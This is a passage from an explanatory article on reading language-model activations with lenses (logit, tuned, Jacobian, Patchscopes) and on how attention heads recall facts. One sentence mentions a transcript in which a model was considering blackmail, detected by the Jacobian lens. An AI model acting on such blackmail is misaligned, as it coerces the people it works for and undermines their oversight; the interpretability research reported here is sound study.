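These missing answers are a problem for anyone who reads a top-50 list as an inventory of what the model knows. How serious the problem is depends on how the researchers defined extraction and on what attention does to the subject's vector.

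### What counts as an extraction

For each query, the researchers went through the layers and projected the update that each attention sublayer adds at the last position of the prompt onto the vocabulary. If the top token was the model's final prediction, they recorded an extraction event at that layer.

In GPT-2, 68.2 per cent of queries had an extraction event in at least one layer, and the average query had 2.15 such layers. The MLP sublayers produced the final answer as their top token for only 31.3 per cent of queries.

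The test is strict in one respect, because the answer has to rank above more than 50,000 other tokens in a single update. If three layers each ranked "Apple" second, behind a different word each time, the sum of their updates could easily rank "Apple" first, but there would be no extraction event. So attention may well have supplied the answer in some of the remaining 31.8 per cent of queries too.

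It is also lenient because an extraction event does not show that the answer came from the subject's position. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the extraction rate fell to 30.2 per cent, nearly half of the original rate. When they let it attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the rate was 44.4 per cent. The subject matters a great deal, but attention can sometimes produce the answer without drawing directly on the subject's position. Information about the subject may have moved to later words at an earlier layer, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The question alone may also favour one answer, since a question about someone's native language, for example, has only a few likely answers.

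### What an average rank of 999.5 says

By definition, the answer ranks first in the attention update at every extraction event, but its average rank in the subject's own projection is 999.5. Attention therefore does more than copy the subject's top token to the end of the prompt. A rank of about 1,000 is still within the top 2 per cent of the vocabulary, so the logit lens detects some trace of the answer.

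But a mean rank is very sensitive to outliers. If 90 out of 100 answers were at rank 10 and the other ten were at rank 9,905, the mean would be 999.5, and a top-50 list would contain 90 of the answers. If half were at rank 999 and half at rank 1,000, the mean would be the same, but a top-50 list would contain none of them. Geva and colleagues report the mean but not the median, so either distribution is possible. At the extreme, if every missing answer were in last place and all the others were at rank 50, fewer than 2 per cent of the answers would have to be missing from the top 50 to produce the mean they report.

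The true share is probably much higher than that, because real ranks are unlikely to be so polarised. But the case for it depends more on how attention heads work than on the average.

### How a head can promote a low-scoring word

An attention head multiplies the subject's vector by two matrices. The first, W_V, compresses the vector, from 1,600 numbers to 64 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The second, W_O, expands the result back to 1,600. Researchers often treat the two as a single value-output matrix, W_VO.

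The route from the subject to the answer goes like this:

1. The head at the last position assigns some attention weight α to the subject's last token.
2. W_V keeps 64 combinations of the numbers in the subject's vector h and discards everything else.
3. W_O writes those 64 numbers into a full-sized vector, which can point in a completely different direction from h.
4. The model adds this vector, scaled by α, to the residual stream at the last position, where the unembedding matrix will eventually score it.

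Let u be the row of the unembedding matrix for some word. Ignoring normalisation, and writing h as a row vector and u as a column, the two scores for that word are

logit lens: h u

through the head: α h W_VO u

The lens compares h with u, while the head in effect compares h with W_VO u, which is a different direction. A word's rank can therefore differ between the two comparisons.

The earlier toy model can show this. The vector for "Eiffel Tower" was (2, 1, −1, x), and the lens could not read the fourth coordinate. Let x be 4, and add a fifth word, "Gustave", to the vocabulary with the row (0, −1, 1, 0). Suppose a head reads only the fourth coordinate, writes it along (0, −1, 1, 0), and has an attention weight of 0.5. Its output is 0.5 × 4 × (0, −1, 1, 0) = (0, −2, 2, 0).

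| Token | Score in the subject's list | Score in the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | −2 |
| France | 2 | −2 |
| iron | 2 | 0 |
| Gustave | −2 | 4 |
| banana | −3 | 2 |

"Gustave" goes from fourth place to first. If x were 0, the subject's list would be identical, but the head would output nothing and the model would have no idea who the engineer was. (The head also puts "banana" second, so its output is not a tidy list of facts either.)

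To test whether real heads have associations like this in their weights, Geva and colleagues took the embedding of each token in the subject's name, multiplied it by a head's value-output matrix, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. If the answer was among the top ten tokens, they counted the head as encoding the subject-answer pair. They found such a head for 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 the pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads encoded hundreds of pairs.

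A random token would do far worse. One layer of this GPT-2 has 25 heads, so a three-token name gives 75 lists of ten tokens, and a given random token would be in at least one of them about 1.5 per cent of the time. The method only approximates normal operation, in which a head receives the enriched vector for the whole name. The embedding of "Need" can't contain much information about the Space Needle. Some of the other 60 or 70 per cent of events may involve heads that give the right answer only when they receive the enriched vector.

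These results suggest another reason a known fact can be missing from the list. If a head's weights associate a subject with its attribute, the subject's vector only has to identify the subject. The attribute does not need to be in that vector, because the head adds it at the end of the prompt.

### Using heads to read the Colosseum

If a head compares the subject's vector with its own set of directions, a researcher can use it as a lens. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, did this with the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. They took the enriched vector at the subject's last token, applied a head's value-output matrix as if all the attention were on that token, and projected the result. These are some of the tokens that received more than 1 per cent:

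| Head, and the kind of question it serves | The Colosseum | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, head 2 (country) | Italy, Rome, Roman, Italian | USA, America, Chicago |
| Layer 17, head 17 (country) | Italy, Italian, Rome, Roma | Jordan, Nile |
| Layer 21, head 9 (sport) | fight | basketball, shooting, shot |
| Layer 18, head 14 (university) | none | Chicago, Illinois |

Each head produces a different list for the same subject. The sports head gives "fight" for the Colosseum, which is a reasonable answer even though people wouldn't normally ask about a building's sport. Any one of these lists gives a very narrow idea of what the vector contains, and the ordinary logit lens has the same limitation because it also produces only one list.

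The output of a head can also be misleading. One of the country heads apparently treats Michael Jordan as something in the Middle East. Another outputs "Swedish" and "Sweden" as well as "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

Chughtai and colleagues mainly wanted to work out how such heads combine to produce an answer. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each head added directly to the score of the correct answer, and split this contribution by the tokens the head was attending to. A subject head gets more than ten times as much of its contribution from the subject's tokens as from the words of the relation. The reverse is true of a relation head, and mixed heads are in between.

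Relation heads hardly depend on the subject. When a question asks for a country, they raise the scores of many countries at once, and the MLPs at the last position have much the same effect. Subject heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes, often regardless of the question. For example, one subject head raises "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. The correct answer scores highest because the relation heads, the MLPs and the subject heads all raise its score.

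For example, suppose the subject heads add 5 to Rome, 4 to Italy and nothing to Spain, while the relation heads and MLPs add 1 to Rome and 3 to each country. Italy then has the highest total, with 7 against 6 for Rome and 3 for Spain, although Rome would rank first if only the subject heads counted.

The model's actual output for the Colosseum shows traces of both contributions. Italy ranks first, Albania second, Rome third, Egypt 14th, Greece 16th and "ancient" 34th. Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. These figures exclude several components that lowered the score.

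They also removed the direct contribution of each group in turn. For questions about which country something is in, the average loss with nothing removed was 0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60 per cent for the correct answer. That probability fell to about 17 per cent without the subject heads and to less than 2 per cent without the relation heads.

This account differs from the one Geva and colleagues proposed, in which the last position uses the relation as a query to extract the matching attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention to the subject changed with the question in an interpretable way, all for country attributes. Their evidence comes from a small set of prompts with common answers, such as sports and countries, and mostly from one model, so their account may not hold for every fact.

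If the additive account is even partly right, the correct answer can be recalled despite a low rank in the subject's list. When the question asks for a landmark's country, the answer only has to rank above the other countries, because the rest of the model already raises countries above everything else. The correct country could be at rank 800, behind hundreds of words about architecture and tourism, and still be the highest-ranked country.

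The information may also have left the subject's position before a head reads it. In a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, the researchers found a head that attended only to the relation's words but still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they prevented the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head stopped favouring the right sport, so another component had evidently moved the information to the relation's words first.

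### Effects that pass through later layers

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, give a general description of what the logit lens omits. If a researcher adds a small vector v to the residual stream, every later sublayer receives a slightly different input and changes its own output in response. Let J₁ and J₂ be the matrices that describe this response for two later sublayers. The total change at the end is

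(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The first term is v itself, which reaches the output unchanged. This direct effect is the only term the logit lens keeps. The other terms are indirect effects, in which one sublayer processes v, or the second processes the first's output. A vector at layer 40 of the 48-layer GPT-2 has 16 sublayers ahead of it, so its expansion has 65,536 terms. The lens keeps only one of them, though many of the others may be tiny.

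For a factual question, the subject's vector contributes to the answer even less directly than the formula suggests. The direct path from the vector stays at the subject's position and ends in a prediction of the word after the name. The answer comes several words later, and the vector can influence it there only through an attention head. Unless the name is the last thing in the prompt, the vector's entire contribution to the answer is therefore an indirect effect.

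Lee and colleagues tested how much the indirect terms help, using features from sparse autoencoders. These features are directions that a separately trained network finds in the residual stream, each ideally standing for one concept. They amplified a feature, recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's predictions, and counted how many were in each lens's top 25.

In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens found 12.6 per cent of them, the tuned lens 12.0 per cent, and Query Lens, which includes the indirect terms, 15.2 per cent. In a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, the score rose from 6.1 per cent with the logit lens to 10.6 per cent with Query Lens. Query Lens had a larger advantage for features in earlier layers, as expected if it recovers what later sublayers do.

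Still, 15.2 per cent is fewer than four tokens out of 25. This is probably in part because the matrices describe the response to a very small change, and amplifying a feature is a large change. The percentages are also for single features, not whole subject vectors, so they don't measure how often a subject's attribute is missing.

In the same study, Lee and colleagues also trained simple linear maps to predict how each later layer of GPT-2 Small responds to a feature, and compared the parts of the residual stream that the maps used. These parts overlapped much more for maps to the same layer than for maps to different layers. They conclude that each layer reads features through its own small subspace. If this is also true of subject vectors, layer 30 could read an attribute that layer 40 barely reads, and no single list of top tokens would represent what both layers read.

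### Vectors that steer but cannot be read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* looks for cases in which a vector changes the model's answer but the lens doesn't find that answer at any layer. It tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital, forming a plural or naming a word's first letter.

The study makes a function vector for a task by averaging the model's activations on 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average on the same 15 prompts without them. A task counts as steerable if adding the vector on prompts without examples gives more than 10 per cent correct answers. It counts as decodable if the logit lens, applied to prompts without examples or the vector, has the correct token in its top ten more than 10 per cent of the time at its best layer.

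Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, ten were steerable but not decodable, three were decodable but not steerable, and one was neither. The most striking factual case was country capitals in the base Llama model. The vector produced correct answers 88 per cent of the time with the best prompt wording and 66.5 per cent on average over eight wordings, while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6 per cent.

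That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the base Llama model itself got only 8 per cent of the capitals right on bare prompts. A lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to find an answer that the model was not about to give. The lens's score is low even at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens is essentially the model's own output step. The scoring also differs. Steering succeeds if the answer occurs anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens has to find it as the very next token.

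The paper also checks whether mismatched coordinates between layers could explain the result. It trains a restricted tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each coordinate at each layer but cannot mix coordinates. This part of the paper counts 14 steerable but undecodable cases instead of ten, and the tuned lens brings only one of them above the threshold. The other 13 could still involve a rotation, which this kind of lens cannot undo.

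A small neural network trained to read the activations did better, recovering the answers in five of the original ten cases. In those five, the activations contained the information in a form that the unembedding matrix could not decode. The study controlled for lucky guesses by training a second network on shuffled answers. This control was needed for object colours, where the first network had the right colour in its top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the second did at least as well.

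All of this concerns task vectors, which are quite unlike subject representations. A subject's vector could plausibly contain the subject's attributes, but a task vector that means roughly "give the capital" has to work for France and Japan alike, so there is no reason for it to contain Paris or Tokyo. In the study, projecting task vectors onto the vocabulary gives fragments like "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steer with over 90 per cent accuracy. Still, a subject vector's top tokens, like a task vector's, are a poor guide to what later layers will do with it.

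### Many attributes in one vector

If the model keeps a subject's many attributes in a single vector, they all have to fit there. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give a theory of how this could work in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They consider N subjects and R relations, with a random answer for each combination, and prove that a one-layer transformer with a small MLP can store all the facts in vectors of length 6R log N + 1. In their construction, a subject's vector has one block for each relation, which holds the answer for that relation, and the MLP only has to select the block for the queried relation.

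Models trained on this task seem to learn something similar. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations (65,536 facts), learned vectors of length 128 were enough for perfect recall, while fixed random vectors needed a length of at least 512. A separate linear map for each relation could read nearly every answer from the learned vectors. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a new set of random facts. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining, so the MLP had learned to select and not just to memorise.

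The logit lens should work poorly in such a scheme. A city can be one person's birthplace and another's workplace, and the two blocks store it in different coordinates. The unembedding matrix has only one row for the city, which can't match both encodings.

Crowding is a problem even without blocks. If a 128-dimensional vector is the sum of 16 random unit attribute vectors, each attribute scores about 1 on its own row. Unrelated words score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so roughly 0.2 per cent of them score above 1 by chance. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 100 unrelated words therefore rank above a typical attribute, which falls outside the top 50 even though the vector contains it at full strength. If the question narrows the choice to 200 countries, the expected number of wrong countries ranked above the right one is only about 0.4. Real models have more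 dimensions and their word vectors are far from random, but relation heads do seem to narrow the choice in this way.

The theory also predicts what kind of mistakes a model makes. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to store everything, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were other attributes of the same subject. A vector can still contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, since at a length of 48 the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096 in those cases.

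For pretrained models the evidence is correlational. The researchers took vectors at the last token of a subject's name in five models. For each relation, they trained a linear map, closely related to linear relational embeddings, to turn these vectors towards the unembedding row of the answer. They tested the maps on subjects absent from the training data. On a public set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, restricted to those the models knew, the maps ranked the right token first in the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. The maps were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Some correct readings may rest on shortcuts such as a Swedish-sounding name, but a researcher who knows which relation to look for can still read the answer from the vector much more often than by chance.

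### How much an absence should count

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a model knows which country a landmark is in, and then doesn't find the country in the top 50 tokens. Suppose also that the country would be missing 99 per cent of the time if the model did not know it. How much the researcher learns depends on how often the country would be missing if the model did know it. If known facts are missing 80 per cent of the time, the probability that the model does not know the country rises only from 50 to 55 per cent. If they are missing 10 per cent of the time, it rises to 91 per cent.

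The average rank of 999.5 is compatible with both figures. The higher one seems more realistic for a specific attribute because heads read directions that the lens does not, some associations are stored in the heads' own weights, and an answer often has to outscore only a few others of its own kind. If so, an answer's absence from the top of the list is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. To treat it as stronger evidence, a researcher would first need to measure how often the answer is missing for facts that the model demonstrably recalls, using the same lens, layer and k.

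## One vector, several lists: lenses that correct for the layer

Different lenses can return completely different words for the same vector, so how often a known fact is missing from a top-k list depends partly on the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. In the middle layers, the logit lens returned mostly noise, and the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence. The Jacobian lens, which the paper introduced, returned words related to what the protein does.

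All three lenses apply the same unembedding matrix, but the last two change the vector first. This makes it hard to tell whether the change reveals information already in the vector or adds it.

### Representational drift

When a layer encodes a word in a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix uses for it, the logit lens misreads the word. Belrose and colleagues call this mismatch representational drift.

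Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for Seattle and (0, 1) for Boston. At layer 20 the model stores Seattle in the second coordinate, as h = (0, 3). Later layers swap the coordinates, so the final vector is (3, 0) and the model outputs "Seattle". The logit lens applied at layer 20 gives Boston a score of 3 and Seattle a score of 0. If a researcher swaps the coordinates before applying the unembedding matrix, Seattle scores 3 and Boston scores 0. Drift can therefore make the logit lens return a plausible wrong answer as well as gibberish.

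The logit lens clearly fails on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from 2021. When Belrose and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. nostalgebraist had already hit this problem in 2021 and tried including the model's last layer in the lens, which helped only somewhat. The lens fails differently on BLOOM, where it often just repeats the input token.

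Belrose and colleagues examined this drift by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers in Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. From layer 4 onwards, two outlier coordinates dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased. The final layer, which is the one the unembedding matrix fits, often differed sharply even from the layers just before it.

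The logit lens's bias toward certain tokens can also be large. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the lens and once using the model's real output. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased, but in GPT-Neo they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

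A word can therefore rank highly for a subject because the lens gives it a high score for every subject. One check is to average each token's score over a few hundred other names, then rank the tokens by how far their scores for this subject exceed their averages. "Archives" would be a good candidate for removal, because it appears in GPT-J's layer 17 lists for both Mark Messier and the iPod Classic.

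### The tuned lens and the next word

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero, but later layers may add roughly the same thing to every vector, so zero is an arbitrary choice. They therefore added a learned constant, b. They also added a learned matrix, A, to convert one layer's coordinates into those of the last:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

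Each layer has its own A and b, and the model stays frozen. Training adjusts A and b to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output at the same position, as measured by KL divergence. This is the sum over all tokens in the vocabulary of p log(p/q), where p is the model's probability and q is the lens's. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total.

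The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens throughout the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, and it is much less biased. But next-token prediction is a poor standard for reading subject representations, because training keeps an attribute in the list only to the extent that it helps to predict the next word. At the end of "Space Needle", for example, training rewards the lens for ranking a comma above Seattle.

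To test how much this matters, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which the model has to work out a particular word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and measured how highly each lens ranked that word. The tuned lens did worse overall than the logit lens, and it found almost none of the words in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The end of a subject's name is a similar position, because the next token usually carries little information about the subject.

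In some layers, the missing words did appear in the tuned lens's list, but lower down, behind the predicted output and similar tokens.

### Common words in the early layers

An early vector may say very little about the next word, but the tuned lens still has to output some distribution. If the vector said nothing at all, the output with the lowest average KL divergence would be the average of the model's final distributions, which is roughly how often each token occurs in text. The constant b can supply most of that without any help from h. (Such a lens would also have zero bias on Belrose and colleagues' measure, because the measure compares only averages.)

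The top tokens of early layers are often just very common tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open models reading Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent in the model's final predictions. Around 80 per cent of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer.

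In early layers, the logit lens's top tokens were mostly rare, meaning outside the 1,000 most frequent. Such tokens make up about 98 per cent of a vocabulary of 50,000, so a lens that picked tokens at random would also produce mostly rare ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the logit lens fails in early layers and that the tuned lens is right. They describe the model as starting with a statistical guess such as "the" and refining it as it gains information about the context.

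They give three reasons for thinking that the common words come from the model and not from the lens:

- The tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does.
- Training uses the same objective at every layer, but the common words dominate only the early ones.
- When they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

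The first two reasons are weak because a lens that fell back on b whenever it could not decode the vector would also match the final averages and rely on b mainly in early layers. The third reason is harder to explain this way, but it covers only one word.

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence for the opposite view. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix A had almost no effect. When they removed b, the tuned lens's output became nearly identical to the logit lens's. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage in these layers comes from the constant b alone, which is the same for every input.

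The two groups studied different models, so both could be right about their own. An early "the" gives no information about the subject, whether it comes from the lens or the model. Removing b from the Pythia lens would directly test the source. If "the" disappeared from the early lists, the lens was supplying it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gets its matrix from the model's own responses to small changes. Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the vector h at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final-layer vectors at t and at later positions. A Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of the final vector per unit of change in number j of h. The lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer:

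J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. The lens beat the other two even with only ten prompts. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

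This lens suits subject representations better than the logit lens does because it averages over later positions, and so includes effects that pass through attention, which the logit lens leaves out. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly. On the published tests, most of the advantage comes from the later positions.

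But averaging also dilutes effects that occur in few contexts. A head that fetches a subject's country only when the text asks for one does nothing at most positions. Suppose it raises Italy's score by 2 at one pair of positions in a hundred. It then adds only 0.02 to the average, while a weak effect of 0.1 that occurs everywhere adds the full 0.1. The Jacobian lens should therefore favour words that a vector promotes in most contexts over facts that matter for a few particular questions. (The entity lens, a later variant, estimates the average on names of one type instead of general text.)

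In practice, a minority of position pairs dominates the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair. Many of the largest values were for a position's effect on itself or its near neighbours, especially in later layers, so the lens captures shorter-range effects than its formula suggests. Other large values involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. When Yan and colleagues built the lens from only the top 10 to 20 per cent of positions, it became significantly better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

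### Derivatives or regression?

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens relies on correlations, whereas their own lens relies on causal effects. Nanda explains why this should matter, using a vector that contains the concept of basketball. A regression from that layer to the last finds what usually appears at the end when the concept is present, including associations that later layers compute. A derivative measures what would change if the vector contained slightly more of the concept. Nanda argues that such a small change doesn't trigger the further processing, so the derivative-based lens returns only what is already in the vector.

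Yan and colleagues show that the contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear fit when the vectors at a layer follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions). For example, if f(h) = h³ and h is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If h is instead always 1 or −1, which gives the same mean and variance, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1.

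The proof treats the final vector as a function of h alone, but in real text that vector also depends on other positions, whose contents are correlated with h. If "Bulls" comes a few words before "Jordan", a regression may attribute effects of "Bulls" to the vector at "Jordan". The Jacobian holds the vector at "Bulls" fixed, so it should keep some of its causal advantage even with Gaussian vectors.

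The Jacobian lens can still add something that the vector doesn't contain, because J contains the average response of all the later layers. If those layers generally turn a little more "France" into a little more "Paris", the lens will do the same to a vector that contains only France. But it can't look up a fact that depends on an exact combination of inputs, as a full MLP can, because it is a single fixed matrix.

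The lens's output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. Yan and colleagues found that the approximation error in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was largest in the early layers, which makes a failure of the lens more likely. This is a problem for research on factual recall, because the early MLPs that matter so much for enrichment are probably in those layers.

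The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it can return only part of a word that spans several tokens. In one transcript it returned "black" for a model considering blackmail, and in another test the closest it came to "photosynthesis" was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension with directions for about 12,700 whole words, which found both words. But each direction is an average of the vectors that precede the word, and the extension sometimes returns the answer early, as the tuned lens does.

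### Tests on GPT-2, Qwen and Minerva

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens finds the most content that the logit lens misses in layers about 38 to 58 per cent of the way through the model. Layer 25 of the 48-layer GPT-2, where Mark Messier's list had "Jr" and "Sr" but no hockey words, falls within that range, at 52 per cent. But the Jacobian lens might not be a good way to find out whether the hockey words were already in that vector, because a replication on two smaller GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, found that it did worse than the logit lens.

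The replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one, and the two were nearly tied at the remaining layer. At early layers of the smaller model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

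This result agrees with the original paper. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage because they want the lens to show what the model computes on the way to its output.

The replication's other test is more relevant because it covered the next five tokens, and the Jacobian lens is supposed to take later positions into account. The lens did worse there too. In the smaller model, it trailed by 8 to 9 nats at each of the five positions, giving the actual token a probability about 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. In the larger model, the gap grew from 5 nats at one token ahead to more than 7 at five tokens ahead. However, most upcoming tokens in ordinary text are common words, and predicting them is different from finding a concept that the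 model never states.

The replication also examined token frequency. GPT-2's output step gives each token a constant score that does not depend on the vector, and both lenses include it. The constant's correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.656, so frequency accounts for about 43 per cent of its variation. Subtracting the constant made both lenses much worse at the first layer, from rank 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens, but the logit lens was still better.

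A lens can score well on next-token prediction by returning common tokens whatever the vector contains. In a related experiment, the replication kept only the largest 1 per cent of the numbers in J, and the Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it had only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

Nanda's replication used tests much closer to the originals. Anthropic had asked him for a public review and shared a draft in advance. With two junior researchers, he fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not. He thinks mistakes in the replication or a less capable model could explain the failures. The association test scores looked poor, but he counts the test as a success because his data accepted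 only one answer and closely related words ranked much higher than others. That judgement is reasonable, but he made it after seeing the results. He also found the experiments on two-step questions hard to interpret for this model.

Nanda is persuaded that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, but he expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

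*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides a third comparison. It applied both lenses to Minerva-7B, an open Italian and English model, to find prompts on which the model seems to hold information that it does not state. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts, including all 21 that the logit lens found. In the early layers, each lens found some that the other missed, six against four, which the paper attributes to noise. The middle-layer result is also weak evidence that the Jacobian lens is better, because if the lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favour it one time in sixteen.

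| Model | What the lens had to find | Result for the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A word the model works out but does not output | Best of three lenses on all six sets of prompts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model's next token | Worst of three lenses |
| GPT-2, two sizes | The model's next token | Worse than the logit lens at 33 of 34 layers |
| GPT-2, two sizes | The next five tokens of the text | Worse than the logit lens at every distance |
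| Qwen 3.6 27B | A word the model works out but does not output | Mixed |
| Minerva-7B, middle layers | Information the model does not state | 25 prompts, against 21 for the logit lens |

The results conflict much less when we separate the tests by what they measure. The GPT-2 replication did not test whether the Jacobian lens finds unstated concepts, so it is not evidence that the lens fails to find them. But given its results, we can't assume that the lens's advantage on large models extends to GPT-2. The logit lens works unusually well on that family, so there is less to correct, and small models may have fewer intermediate concepts to find. Running the six sets of prompts on GPT-2 would be a fairer test, provided the model could answer them.

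### Patchscopes and facts recalled afresh

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, replaces the fixed matrix with the model itself. As Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, it works like this:

1. Run a text containing the subject through the model, and keep the vector at its last token.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for the information, such as "The name of the city is", with a placeholder where the subject would go.
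3. Run the second prompt, but replace the placeholder's vector at some layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model run on from there and generate text.

The output can be several words long instead of a single token. The two runs can use the same model, which requires no training, or different models.

The weakness is that the second run can add knowledge missing from the saved vector. Suppose the vector contains little more than the name "Space Needle". After it is inserted, the remaining layers can add facts about the building, as they would in any other text, and the model will answer "Seattle" even though the saved vector didn't contain that fact. By contrast, the unembedding matrix cannot retrieve a building's location.

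Li and colleagues first checked whether a model could pass the usual tests without the vector. On six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same model got 64 per cent when it received the question as ordinary text, and so did LIT, a method that trains a second model to answer questions about activations. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method has read anything from the vector beyond the subject's name.

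The Patchscopes score was also generous, because the method inserted the vector at every layer in turn and counted an answer as correct if any of the outputs contained it. When Li and colleagues used a single source layer and a single insertion layer, accuracy on athletes' sports fell from 73 to 16 per cent.

They then trained one model on biographies of invented people and used a second model, without that training, to read its vectors. If the second model reads facts from the vectors, it should be able to recover the ones in the biographies. In the first version of the data, people's attributes fitted their names, and LIT identified the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so that they no longer matched the names, this fell to 3 per cent. The second model had evidently been inferring the country from the names. When the attributes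 themselves were invented, neither method got anything right, although the first model had learned them.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with equally damaging results. They trained only the second model on the facts and gave it vectors from a model that hadn't been trained on them. A faithful method should have scored zero, but Patchscopes scored between 24 and 50 per cent, depending on the attribute, and LIT between 12 and 45 per cent. These scores can't reflect knowledge in the vectors. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers. This is especially likely for Patchscopes, which made many attempts.

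If both runs use the same model and a researcher only wants to know whether the model has a fact, it doesn't matter whether the second run recalled it, because the fact is in the model's weights either way. It matters a great deal if the researcher claims that the fact was already in the vector at layer 10. Inserting the vector at a late layer leaves the second run fewer layers in which to recall the fact, but drift becomes a problem again, because a vector from layer 10 may not be in the coordinates that layer 30 uses.

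### Is there a right answer?

Another 2026 method is the Geometric Lens, whose developers argue that a vector has one true meaning. They object that the other corrected lenses all depend on something outside the vector and the model (a training set, a corpus of prompts or a second prompt), so nothing determines which lens is right when two of them disagree.

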